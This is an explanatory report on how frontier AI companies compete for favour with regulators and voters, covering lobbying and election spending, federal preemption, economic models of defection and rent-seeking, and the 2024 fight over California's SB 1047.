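# Rivalry among AI companies for the favor of regulators and the public

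## The companies, what they want from government, and how they seek it

A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable artificial intelligence models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators call these companies frontier developers, and usually define the term by the computing power a company uses and sometimes by its revenue. Since 2024, state legislatures, Congress and the White House have argued over what these companies must do to keep their models safe, who pays when a model does harm, and whether states may write their own rules. The companies have joined these debates, often on opposite sides.

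In 2026, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions of dollars attacking and defending Alex Bores, a candidate in a Manhattan congressional primary who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law. The split is a little puzzling, because weak rules would save all the AI companies money, and so few companies might be expected to hold a joint political position, openly or tacitly. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from that June, the independent researcher Molly White said the fight mirrored the commercial contest between the two companies. Other accounts treat such a split as one company defecting from the joint position, or as a scramble for government favors.

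The two main election groups disagree less than the campaign ads suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). They differ most over whether a single federal standard should override state law.

### The companies and their business

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the largest public audience. In August 2026 it reported reaching more than one billion weekly users and more than two million businesses (OpenAI, 2026). That month its finance chief told shareholders that businesses now bring in more of its revenue than consumers do (The Next Web, *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*). ChatGPT also carries advertising, and by October OpenAI had signed up 100,000 advertisers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI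 could have the upper hand*). Laws on children's use of chatbots, on privacy or on targeted ads therefore affect much of its business. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock listing, which it does not expect before 2027 (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*).

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells its Claude models mostly to other companies. PitchBook (2026) put business customers at 80 percent of its revenue in June. Anthropic reported in its listing documents that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September (summarized in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It has no plan to sell advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Most of its revenue depends on usage, often without a long-term commitment, so customers who lose confidence can leave quickly,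 which gives Anthropic a commercial reason, among any others, to maintain a reputation for caution.

Anthropic told prospective investors that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Its managers have also answered to public shareholders since November 19, 2026, when its shares began trading after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history.

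Google and Microsoft have more than one stake in the outcome. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through search and phones. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) considers this combination Google's main strength. Microsoft relies heavily on models from other developers. Both companies, like Amazon, rent computing power to Anthropic and resell its models, and Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to the three at no less than $269 billion. A rule that hurt Anthropic would help Google sell Gemini but endanger one of Google's largest cloud customers. Google has also fought two federal antitrust suits, which gives it reasons unrelated to AI safety to seek goodwill in Washington.

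Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes its money from advertising. Its distinctive interest in AI law comes from open weights, the published numbers of a trained model that anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, or watch what people do with it, and a law that held the developer responsible for altered copies would threaten the practice. Meta's support for open models has varied with its strategy. It launched the open-weight Llama models in February 2023 and later mixed open releases with closed ones, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In August Meta promised open models again, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay contrasting the company with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ars Technica's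 *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) adds that those two rivals had lobbied Washington for help against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. US government agencies supplied one-fifth of SpaceX's revenue of roughly $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That figure covers the merged businesses, and the work in question is largely launches and satellites. Still, a frontier developer inside such a company has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than one that sells only chatbots.

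Nvidia sells the chips on which most of the others train their models, and it can prosper whichever of them wins. It needs the government's permission to export. The Trump administration barred sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia has a China problem* (2025).

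The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, which can seldom afford large compliance departments. It does not train frontier models, but it owns a stake in OpenAI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, writes that the firm's political allies believe regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. The argument about incumbents fits the firm's start-up investments better than its stake in OpenAI.

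### What governments and the public can give or withhold

A government's most basic power over a company is deciding whether it may sell its products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. A competitor may have prompted the order. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models, found a weakness in Fable and reported it to the White House. Some of those reports add that Amazon told Anthropic first, so concern about the flaw explains Amazon's actions about as well as rivalry does.

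The government can also use contracts to put pressure on AI companies. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

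Legislators and courts also decide who pays for an accident. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that the losses from one catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. If that is even roughly right, a law that capped a developer's liability or shifted it to customers could be worth more than any government contract. Regulators can also open investigations, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. The federal government licenses chip exports, while state and local officials hold much of the power over the land, water and electricity that data centers need.

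The public has power as customers and as voters, and votes matter more directly to politicians. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, though the question lumped the two together. According to Gage, voters in ten states went against the industry on 40 of 41 local data center measures.

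Skilled employees are scarce, and they have political views of their own. Brad Carson runs Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors stricter AI rules. He told CNBC that the group had received money from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. The group does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot check this.

### The means of influence

Registered lobbying is the oldest and best documented method. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report every quarter what it spent, which bills and issues its lobbyists worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. It does not have to report which side it took, what it asked for, or whom its lobbyists met. Issue One, a nonprofit that studies money in politics, could tell from these reports that Anthropic outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

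A trade association lobbies for many companies and is funded by their dues. It reports its own lobbying but generally not how much each member paid. A company can therefore say nothing about a bill, or speak favorably of it, while an association it helps fund lobbies to defeat it.

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It reports its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, or to state authorities if it works only on state races. Federal law bars government contractors from funding super PACs active in federal elections, though their executives may give their own money. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favors light, national AI rules, draws much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and not from OpenAI. Accounts differ on its other main source. Michigan Public and CNBC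 name the firm Andreessen Horowitz as a donor, while Gage, citing federal filings, attributes the money to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Meta, by contrast, has used company money to fund super PACs in Texas and California.

Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby freely and do some election work, so long as elections are not their main purpose. Their public tax returns omit donors' names, and when one of them gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing generally lists the nonprofit but not its donors. Public First Action is such a group, and the public knows of Anthropic's support because Anthropic announced it. The company gave $20 million in February 2026 and, by Gage's count, $40 million by November. A spokesman told CNBC that the first gift could be used only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. Even with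 that condition, the gift could support political work indirectly by freeing other money in the group's budget.

Publicly endorsing a bill costs a company almost nothing and requires no spending report. The endorsement is valuable because legislators can point to a company that accepts the bill when opponents say it would wreck the industry. An endorsement may come only after a bill has been weakened. Leading the Future supported New York's safety law, the RAISE Act, only after the governor had secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, and it still spent heavily against Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version.

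Election disclosure rules for advertising depend on what the ad says. A company that advertises its chatbot as the safer choice files nothing with election authorities. A group that urges people to vote for or against a federal candidate must report the spending and say in the ad who paid for it. Most ads about AI policy that name no candidate are not subject to federal election reporting.

### State law and federal preemption

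States may regulate AI companies unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents them. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes two forms. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication, when the structure and purpose of a federal law show that Congress meant to displace state rules. Courts find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, and also when a state law obstructs a federal aim such as a uniform national system (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). A federal AI statute that never mentioned the states could still give companies grounds to challenge state safety laws in court.

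An override's reach depends on its design. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which displaces weaker state pollution standards and allows more protective ones. A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Congress could also forbid state AI laws without enacting a federal standard, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described to CNBC as "preempting with nothing".

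A company that sells the same model in every state has an ordinary reason to want federal preemption of state laws, whether it prefers strict rules or lenient ones. Leading the Future calls for a single national framework. Carson, on the other side, has fought attempts to override state laws, but told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington adopted a comprehensive federal approach. Much of their dispute is therefore about what Congress must enact before overriding state laws. A president acting alone has less power to override them, because an executive order cannot do so without some authority from Congress or the Constitution.

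### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on frontier developers. |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration barred exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the ban. |
| July 2025 | The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. |
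| August 2025 | Backers of Leading the Future announced the super PAC network. |
| September 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on safety disclosure. |
| December 2025 | President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. SpaceX absorbed xAI. |
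| June 2026 | Anthropic took two models offline after a federal export order. SpaceX listed its shares. Bores lost his primary. |
| August 2026 | Meta returned to open weights. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic against the Department of War. |
| September 2026 | A divided appeals court panel upheld the department's supply-chain designation of Anthropic. Trump met technology executives at the White House. |
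| October 2026 | Anthropic published its listing documents. |
| November 2026 | Voters chose a new Congress on November 3. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. |
| December 2026 | Post-election spending reports to the Federal Election Commission fell due on December 3. |

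## Defection and rent-seeking: two models of a split industry

Economists have two main ways of explaining why a few companies that would all gain from weak rules might still split. One treats the split as defection, in which a company abandons the joint position to win favor from officials, voters or customers at its rivals' expense. The other treats it as rent-seeking, in which companies spend money to gain from government decisions rather than from better or cheaper products, and quarrel because they want the same gains. The first explanation suggests that a split can last as long as the defector still benefits after its rivals respond. The second suggests that the companies have a reason to settle, because fighting one another wastes money they could keep.

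### Who pays for everyone's lobbying

A company that lobbies to defeat a bill helps every other company the bill would have covered, including those that spent nothing. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) builds a theory of interest groups on this problem, which economists call free riding. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of a farmer deciding whether to pay dues to an organization that lobbies for a tariff. The farmer would get the higher price from the tariff with or without paying, and one farmer's dues will almost never determine whether it passes, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay.

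In an industry with few companies, one of them may gain enough from lobbying to pay for it alone. Suppose that defeating a bill would save an industry $500 million and that the campaign against it costs $40 million. A company that would receive a fifth of the savings, or $100 million, would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. If a thousand companies shared the savings equally, each would gain $500,000 and none would pay. Olson points out that the member with the most at stake often ends up paying for the others, which he calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". Once that company has bought as much lobbying as it wants, the smaller beneficiaries have little reason to buy more, so the industry lobbies less than it would if it were a single firm.

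Where no company has a large enough stake, Olson expects joint action only if an organization can use selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or punish those who do not. Professional associations, for instance, offer their members insurance, referrals and certification. Without such incentives, free riders are hard to discipline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that one partner in a two-person exchange can quit when the other stops contributing, but a subgroup that works for the good of a larger group cannot punish free riders that way without harming itself.

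A free rider still wants the bill to fail, whereas a defector helps to pass it or some version of it. But either may decline to join an industry campaign, so a company's silence about a bill is poor evidence that it disagrees with its rivals.

Olson's theory assumes a common interest, so it cannot explain why a company would pay to promote a law that its competitors dread. His claim about group size also holds only under certain conditions. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes a model in which two groups compete, members contribute voluntarily, and each extra dollar is harder to spare than the last. If every winner enjoys the full benefit regardless of group size, each member of the larger group gives less, but the group as a whole gives more. If the winners must instead divide a fixed sum, Olson's conclusion holds, provided that the burden of contributing does not rise too steeply.

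### When a joint position holds

AI companies face one another over similar bills year after year, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds an early version of this reasoning in David Hume, who considered how people discount later benefits, whereas Thomas Hobbes had in effect analyzed a single encounter.

Suppose each company earns C a year while all of them keep to the joint position. A company that leaves alone earns D in the first year. Its rivals then respond, perhaps by attacking it or by copying it, and from then on it earns P a year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the company puts on the future, so that a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today. Staying is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Leaving is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good as leaving when

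δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With C = 10, D = 16 and P = 6, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents keeps cooperating, while one that values it at 50 cents defects. A company might discount the future that heavily because it badly needs good press before a stock listing, or because it doubts that the same rivals will still matter in a year.

The threshold rises if the rivals are slow to respond. If the company collects 16 for four years before they do anything, δ has to reach about 0.88 for the joint position to hold. Rivals will quickly notice a company that courts the public, since it cannot do so in secret, but they may take much longer to detect one that courts officials in private.

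Now suppose the company still earns 12 a year standing alone, even after its rivals retaliate as hard as they can. The formula gives 6/4, or 1.5, but δ cannot exceed 1. The company will leave the group however patient it is, because it does better under punishment than it did as a member.

The size of the first reward, D, is therefore a poor guide to whether a defection will last. A burst of admiring coverage may tempt a company to leave the common line, but it may be back a year later. A lasting defection needs P to exceed C, so the gain from standing apart must survive copying, attack ads and rivals' complaints to officials. It could survive if customers chose the company for its stance and would not switch back, or if the company's cost structure made a strict law cheap for it and expensive for the rest. Even then, rivals can win the company back with a better offer. A company earning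 12 alone would rejoin a common line that paid it 13, and some companies may threaten to stand apart mainly to get that offer.

Outsiders cannot observe these payoffs, and probably few insiders could quantify them. The condition also assumes that the rivals will respond. Retaliation costs money and benefits every company still in the group, so each has a reason to leave it to the others, and Olson's problem returns. Leaders may also keep a position they believe in even while it loses money. An economist can add their satisfaction to P, but then any behavior would fit the model.

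### A contest for a government prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modeled rent-seeking as a contest. In its simplest form it works like a lottery, where each company's chance of winning equals its share of everything spent. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, set out the algebra. Let one company spend x and all the companies together spend X. The company wins a prize V with probability x/X, so it expects to gain Vx/X − x. It stops spending when another dollar would raise its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If n identical companies reason this way, then X = nx and each spends

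x = (n − 1)V/n².

Each wins with probability 1/n. Subtracting what it spent from V/n leaves V/n².

Suppose two developers compete for a government decision worth $400 million to the winner. Each spends $100 million, has an even chance of winning, and nets $100 million on average. Because they spend the same amount, their odds are no different than if neither had spent anything. Had they agreed to spend nothing and split the prize evenly, each would have had $200 million. With ten companies, total spending comes to $360 million, or 90 percent of the prize, and each company nets $4 million on average, compared with $40 million from an even split without the spending.

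Rent-seekers therefore have a strong reason to call a truce. According to Hillman and Ursprung, the economist Gary Becker saw the same incentive and thought that limits on campaign contributions might partly reflect such cooperation. AI companies could cooperate less formally, by no longer funding opposing election groups or by settling on a compromise bill.

A truce is also a joint position, however, and a company can defect from it. If one developer stops spending, the other can take nearly the whole $400 million by spending a token sum. Suppose a similar prize comes up every year, and a broken truce means fighting from then on. Then C = 200, D = 400 and P = 100, and the earlier condition requires δ to be at least two-thirds. For n companies the threshold is n/(n + 1), or about 0.91 for ten. A few large developers could therefore keep a truce more easily than many companies could.

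The public may not benefit when companies agree how to divide a favor instead of fighting over it. The companies can use the money they save to seek a bigger favor, such as a limit on liability that covers all of them. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated companies rather than the public, without any company defecting.

A company that values the prize much more than its rival does may prefer fighting to settling. Corchón shows that in a two-company contest, this happens when one company values the prize more than about 2.41 times as highly as the other and the alternative is an even chance for each. Suppose a ruling is worth $600 million to one developer and $200 million to another. If they fight, the first spends $112.5 million, wins three times out of four, and nets $337.5 million on average. A coin toss would give it an average of $300 million,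 so it would want more than half of any settlement.

Tullock was puzzled that companies seemed to spend much less on politics than his theory implied. Hillman and Ursprung support his two explanations. The first is that voters object to open handouts, so politicians disguise their favors. A government might subsidize near-empty bus routes, for example, which creates jobs for drivers but is worth less to them than higher pay, and people spend less to win a smaller favor. The second is that companies that lobby as a group free ride on one another, so a lone dissenter can hold off a larger but badly organized coalition quite cheaply. Suppose that four companies oppose a fifth, and that each of the five would gain $100 million from winning. If the four acted as one, they would have $400 million at stake and would win four times out of five. If they each decided separately how much to give, they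 would win only half the time, according to the formula in Hillman and Ursprung's paper, and each side would spend only $25 million.

The model fits some political fights poorly. Dickson et al. object that research on contests has focused on winner-take-all prizes, although many real prizes can be shared. A legislature can write half of what each company wants into the same bill, which makes a settlement easier than the lottery suggests. The model also counts all spending on the contest as waste, so it leaves out the public's benefit when a company lobbies for a rule that prevents accidents.

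### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can profit from a rule that gives it no direct benefit if the rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that, unlike selling below cost to drive competitors out, raising their costs can be profitable immediately, doesn't require large financial reserves, and works even if every competitor stays in business. They also noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

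Suppose a safety law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits, reports and staff. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up with revenue of $100 million, and possibly more than the start-up's entire profit.

The start-up's trouble does not automatically help the large company, which has also paid $20 million. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a rule is profitable for the dominant company if it raises the price that company can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises the company's average cost. This usually happens because each additional unit now costs competitors more to produce, so they cut back and prices rise. A flat annual cost does not make a surviving start-up cut back in this way, since serving one more customer costs it no more than before. The cost helps the large company mainly by driving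 start-ups out or discouraging new ones. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional research dealt with costs that vary with output, so it applies imperfectly to a law whose main burden is paperwork.

Lawmakers can spare start-ups by exempting companies below a certain size, and the usual legal definitions of a frontier developer do roughly that. Even with such an exemption, a law could cost one large developer less than another, perhaps because that developer already runs the tests the law would require.

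Salop and Scheffman also describe a case in which every company's costs rise and the industry still makes more money. For this to happen, something must keep newcomers out, customers must find it hard to do without the product, and the cost of an additional unit must rise by more than the average cost. Prices then rise more than average costs do. Under those conditions, the industry's joint position could be to support regulation. A rule that raises profits this way can still be a good one, because customers may be better off even at a higher price if the rule improves the product enough.

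Economists have long been suspicious of companies that welcome regulation. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s and finding that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in eliminating the costly ones. His theory is named after laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned openly for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close. In AI, the Baptists might be people who worry about disasters and the bootlegger a developer that expects to profit from a safety law, though one company could easily employ people with both motives.

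Yandle's theory explains how such an alliance can win, but not how much either motive matters to a particular company. He later called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* adds that the original article leaves out voters, a serious gap when companies are paying for election ads. A later review by another regulatory economist, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), found that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A developer may therefore talk about catastrophic risk under one president and competition with China under another while wanting much the same thing from both.

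### Divided industries and public attention

Research on trade helps to explain when companies in one industry lobby for different things. *Political Cleavages within Industry* (Kim 2017) found that much of the variation in US tariff rates lies within industries rather than between them, and attributes this to differences between products. A company that sells a distinctive product keeps most of the benefit of freer trade in it, so it has a reason to lobby alone, whereas exporters of nearly identical goods can each leave the lobbying to someone else. Domestic producers also have less to fear from a distinctive foreign product, since it is a poor substitute for their own.

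The AI companies' models compete closely, but their businesses differ enough that limits on targeted advertising or liability for altered copies of open models would hurt some companies much more than others. If Kim's reasoning applies to AI, rules like these should divide the companies, while cheaper electricity or a general cap on liability should not. The reasoning may apply only in part, because a government can set a tariff for one narrow product, while a safety law usually covers a whole class of companies.

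Even a united industry often loses. In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith studied postwar lawmaking and found that business lost its legislative battles unless the public was on its side. The study covered well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had taken a position, according to American Affairs. The issues that unite businesses, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most press coverage, so voters pay attention to them.

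Business has more political influence when few people are paying attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) attributes corporate managers' influence more to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators than to campaign donations. Lobbying capacity and deference are much less useful once an issue becomes prominent. An essay on the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which were a dull technical matter until the scandal at the energy company Enron.

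Public attention may also break up a joint position. In the repeated game it would lower C, since it gives politicians a reason to be seen resisting the industry. If C falls from 10 to 8 in the first example, the threshold for δ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and companies that used to support the joint position may abandon it. Something like this happened to British banks after the financial crisis. Drawing on work by Scott James, Culpepper (2021) writes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that once the government was clearly going to impose structural reforms, each large bank turned to its own problems and stopped defending their common interests. Culpepper thinks governments can then play companies off against one another. But the banks split after the government had made up its mind, so their division was at least partly a result of losing. An AI company that endorses a bill which is sure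 to pass may likewise be trying to limit its losses.

Business does not always lose when the public is paying attention. Culpepper notes that Swiss business associations helped turn the public against an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-size firms, though they lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. Companies can also influence how much attention an issue gets. FAOS (2021), in a summary of research on quiet politics, describes attention as socially constructed and keeping politics quiet as something businesses work at. An AI company that buys political ads may instead be drawing attention to an issue. That attention may be brief. After a bill passes, officials still have to settle reporting forms, audit standards and enforcement with few voters watching, and companies that fought over the bill may want the same things at that stage.

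### Four tests for a case

A single act can fit several of these models. A company that endorses a safety law may be defecting, seeking a favor, raising its rivals' costs or acting on a sincere belief, and quite possibly several at once. Four questions help to determine which explanations apply.

1. Did the company bear an avoidable cost? Giving up a contract that it could have kept is a costly signal, something that a company without real convictions would probably find too expensive to copy. Complying with a law that it could not stop tells us very little. Nor is a large political budget enough, since each company in the two-firm contest spends $100 million purely to win a favor.

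2. Did the position last when circumstances changed? A new administration, a stock listing or a weaker version of a bill can all alter what a position is worth. Rent-seeking is a poor explanation for a company that keeps its position after the position has stopped paying. A company that moves may simply have learned something, so it is worth comparing the reasons it gives with what it said before.

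3. Did the position bind the company itself or mainly others? The useful comparison is between the cost a rule adds for the company and the cost it adds for rivals, relative to their revenue and after allowing for what each already does. Size thresholds and requests for exemptions matter here. A rule can bind its sponsor and still hurt competitors more, so a company that fails this test has revealed more about its motives than one that passes.

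4. Did rivals punish, copy or come to terms? If a company holds out under punishment, then either standing alone pays better than the joint position or its leaders care about something besides the payoff. Copying wipes out the company's advantage but may leave the whole industry with a stricter standard. If the rivals come to terms, much depends on who pays for the settlement, because companies can end a quarrel by agreeing on a favor at the public's expense.

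## California's SB 1047 in 2024

On August 21, 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of California's Senate Bill 1047 probably outweighed its costs. The same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. This was the first open split among frontier developers over a safety law. The split was smaller than the letters suggest, because Anthropic had refused to support the bill a month earlier and never endorsed the final version.

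### What the bill required

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. An early version would have required developers to reach a "positive safety determination" before training a powerful model. By March, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) was leading a coalition of trade groups against the bill.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the first threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least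 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered crimes on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms of similar gravity.

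Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and add safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, it would have to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

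Under SB 1047, employees could report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner even if their employer had broken no law. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains that existing California law mainly protected people who reported violations.

The attorney general could sue for damages, an injunction, or a civil penalty. The penalty applied only if a violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation, so a company that spent $100 million on that computing power risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. A less noticed clause voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the law to its customers.

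### The companies' letters

In a July 23 letter headed "support if amended", Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made every change on its list, but did not commit to supporting it if they made only some. It favored mandatory safety protocols but wanted each company to decide what went into its own. Under its proposal, the state would punish companies that published no protocol or lied about it, but would otherwise mostly not intervene before a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a weak protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this approach deterrence, and argued that AI safety was too young a field for a state agency to know which precautions worked.

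Amodei's August letter described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He thought companies like his could manage the burden, and that the law would stop developers from misleading the public about their safety practices. But he was "not certain" that the benefits exceeded the costs, and he still worried about audits and injunctions. He blamed some of the opposition on the bill's backers, who he thought had been slow to remove needless burdens. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final proposal.

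Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate AI, not the states. He said that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that states would compete with federal agencies for a small supply of experts. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China, and that engineers might leave California. The last argument assumed that leaving would help avoid the bill, but *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described the bill as covering any company that did business in the state. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, has an affiliated fund that co-sponsored the bill.

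Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although Kwon objected to giving the attorney general and a new state board authority over weapons risks. Kwon proposed no changes to the bill's wording and did not dispute that OpenAI could comply.

Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they were responsible for everything other people did with them. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft all wrote at length but said little about protecting whistleblowers.

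Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the broadest attack in a letter of August 2, calling the bill vague, unconstitutional and ruinous for start-ups. Some of its evidence was weak. It argued that start-ups would cross the $100 million threshold because many had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. It also counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, so the count did not show that the bill would cover any of the three.

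Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply if its models grew large enough, endorsed the bill on X, calling the decision a "tough call". On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and Meta publicly backed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that their companies could feasibly test for severe harms. The signers included Jan Leike, who had helped run a safety team at OpenAI, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Some signers were contradicting their employers, so a company's letter doesn't reliably show what its staff believed.

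### Who got which amendments

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a substantially amended version. The Center for AI Safety attributes the changes to requests from several parties, including Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* gives the company more of the credit. The letters and the final text support the Center's account, because some changes addressed complaints that appeared only in Andreessen Horowitz's letter.

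| Request or complaint | Who made it | Final bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Removed |
| Limit penalties where no harm has occurred | Anthropic | Largely granted, but the attorney general could still seek injunctions |
| Weigh the quality of a company's protocol when judging its care | Anthropic | Granted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Abolished, though another state agency took over some of its powers |
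| Drop a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and models | Anthropic | Dropped |
| Add a cost threshold for fine-tuning | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Added, at $10 million |
| Limit the shutdown duty to models the developer controls | Andreessen Horowitz | Granted |
| Keep safety documents out of public records requests | Andreessen Horowitz | Granted for protocols and audit reports |
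| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Anthropic, California Chamber of Commerce | Kept |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Anthropic | Kept broad |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Anthropic | Kept at 72 hours |
| Free developers from responsibility for altered copies | Meta, California Chamber of Commerce | Kept, except after costly fine-tuning |
| Leave the subject to the federal government | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce | Refused |

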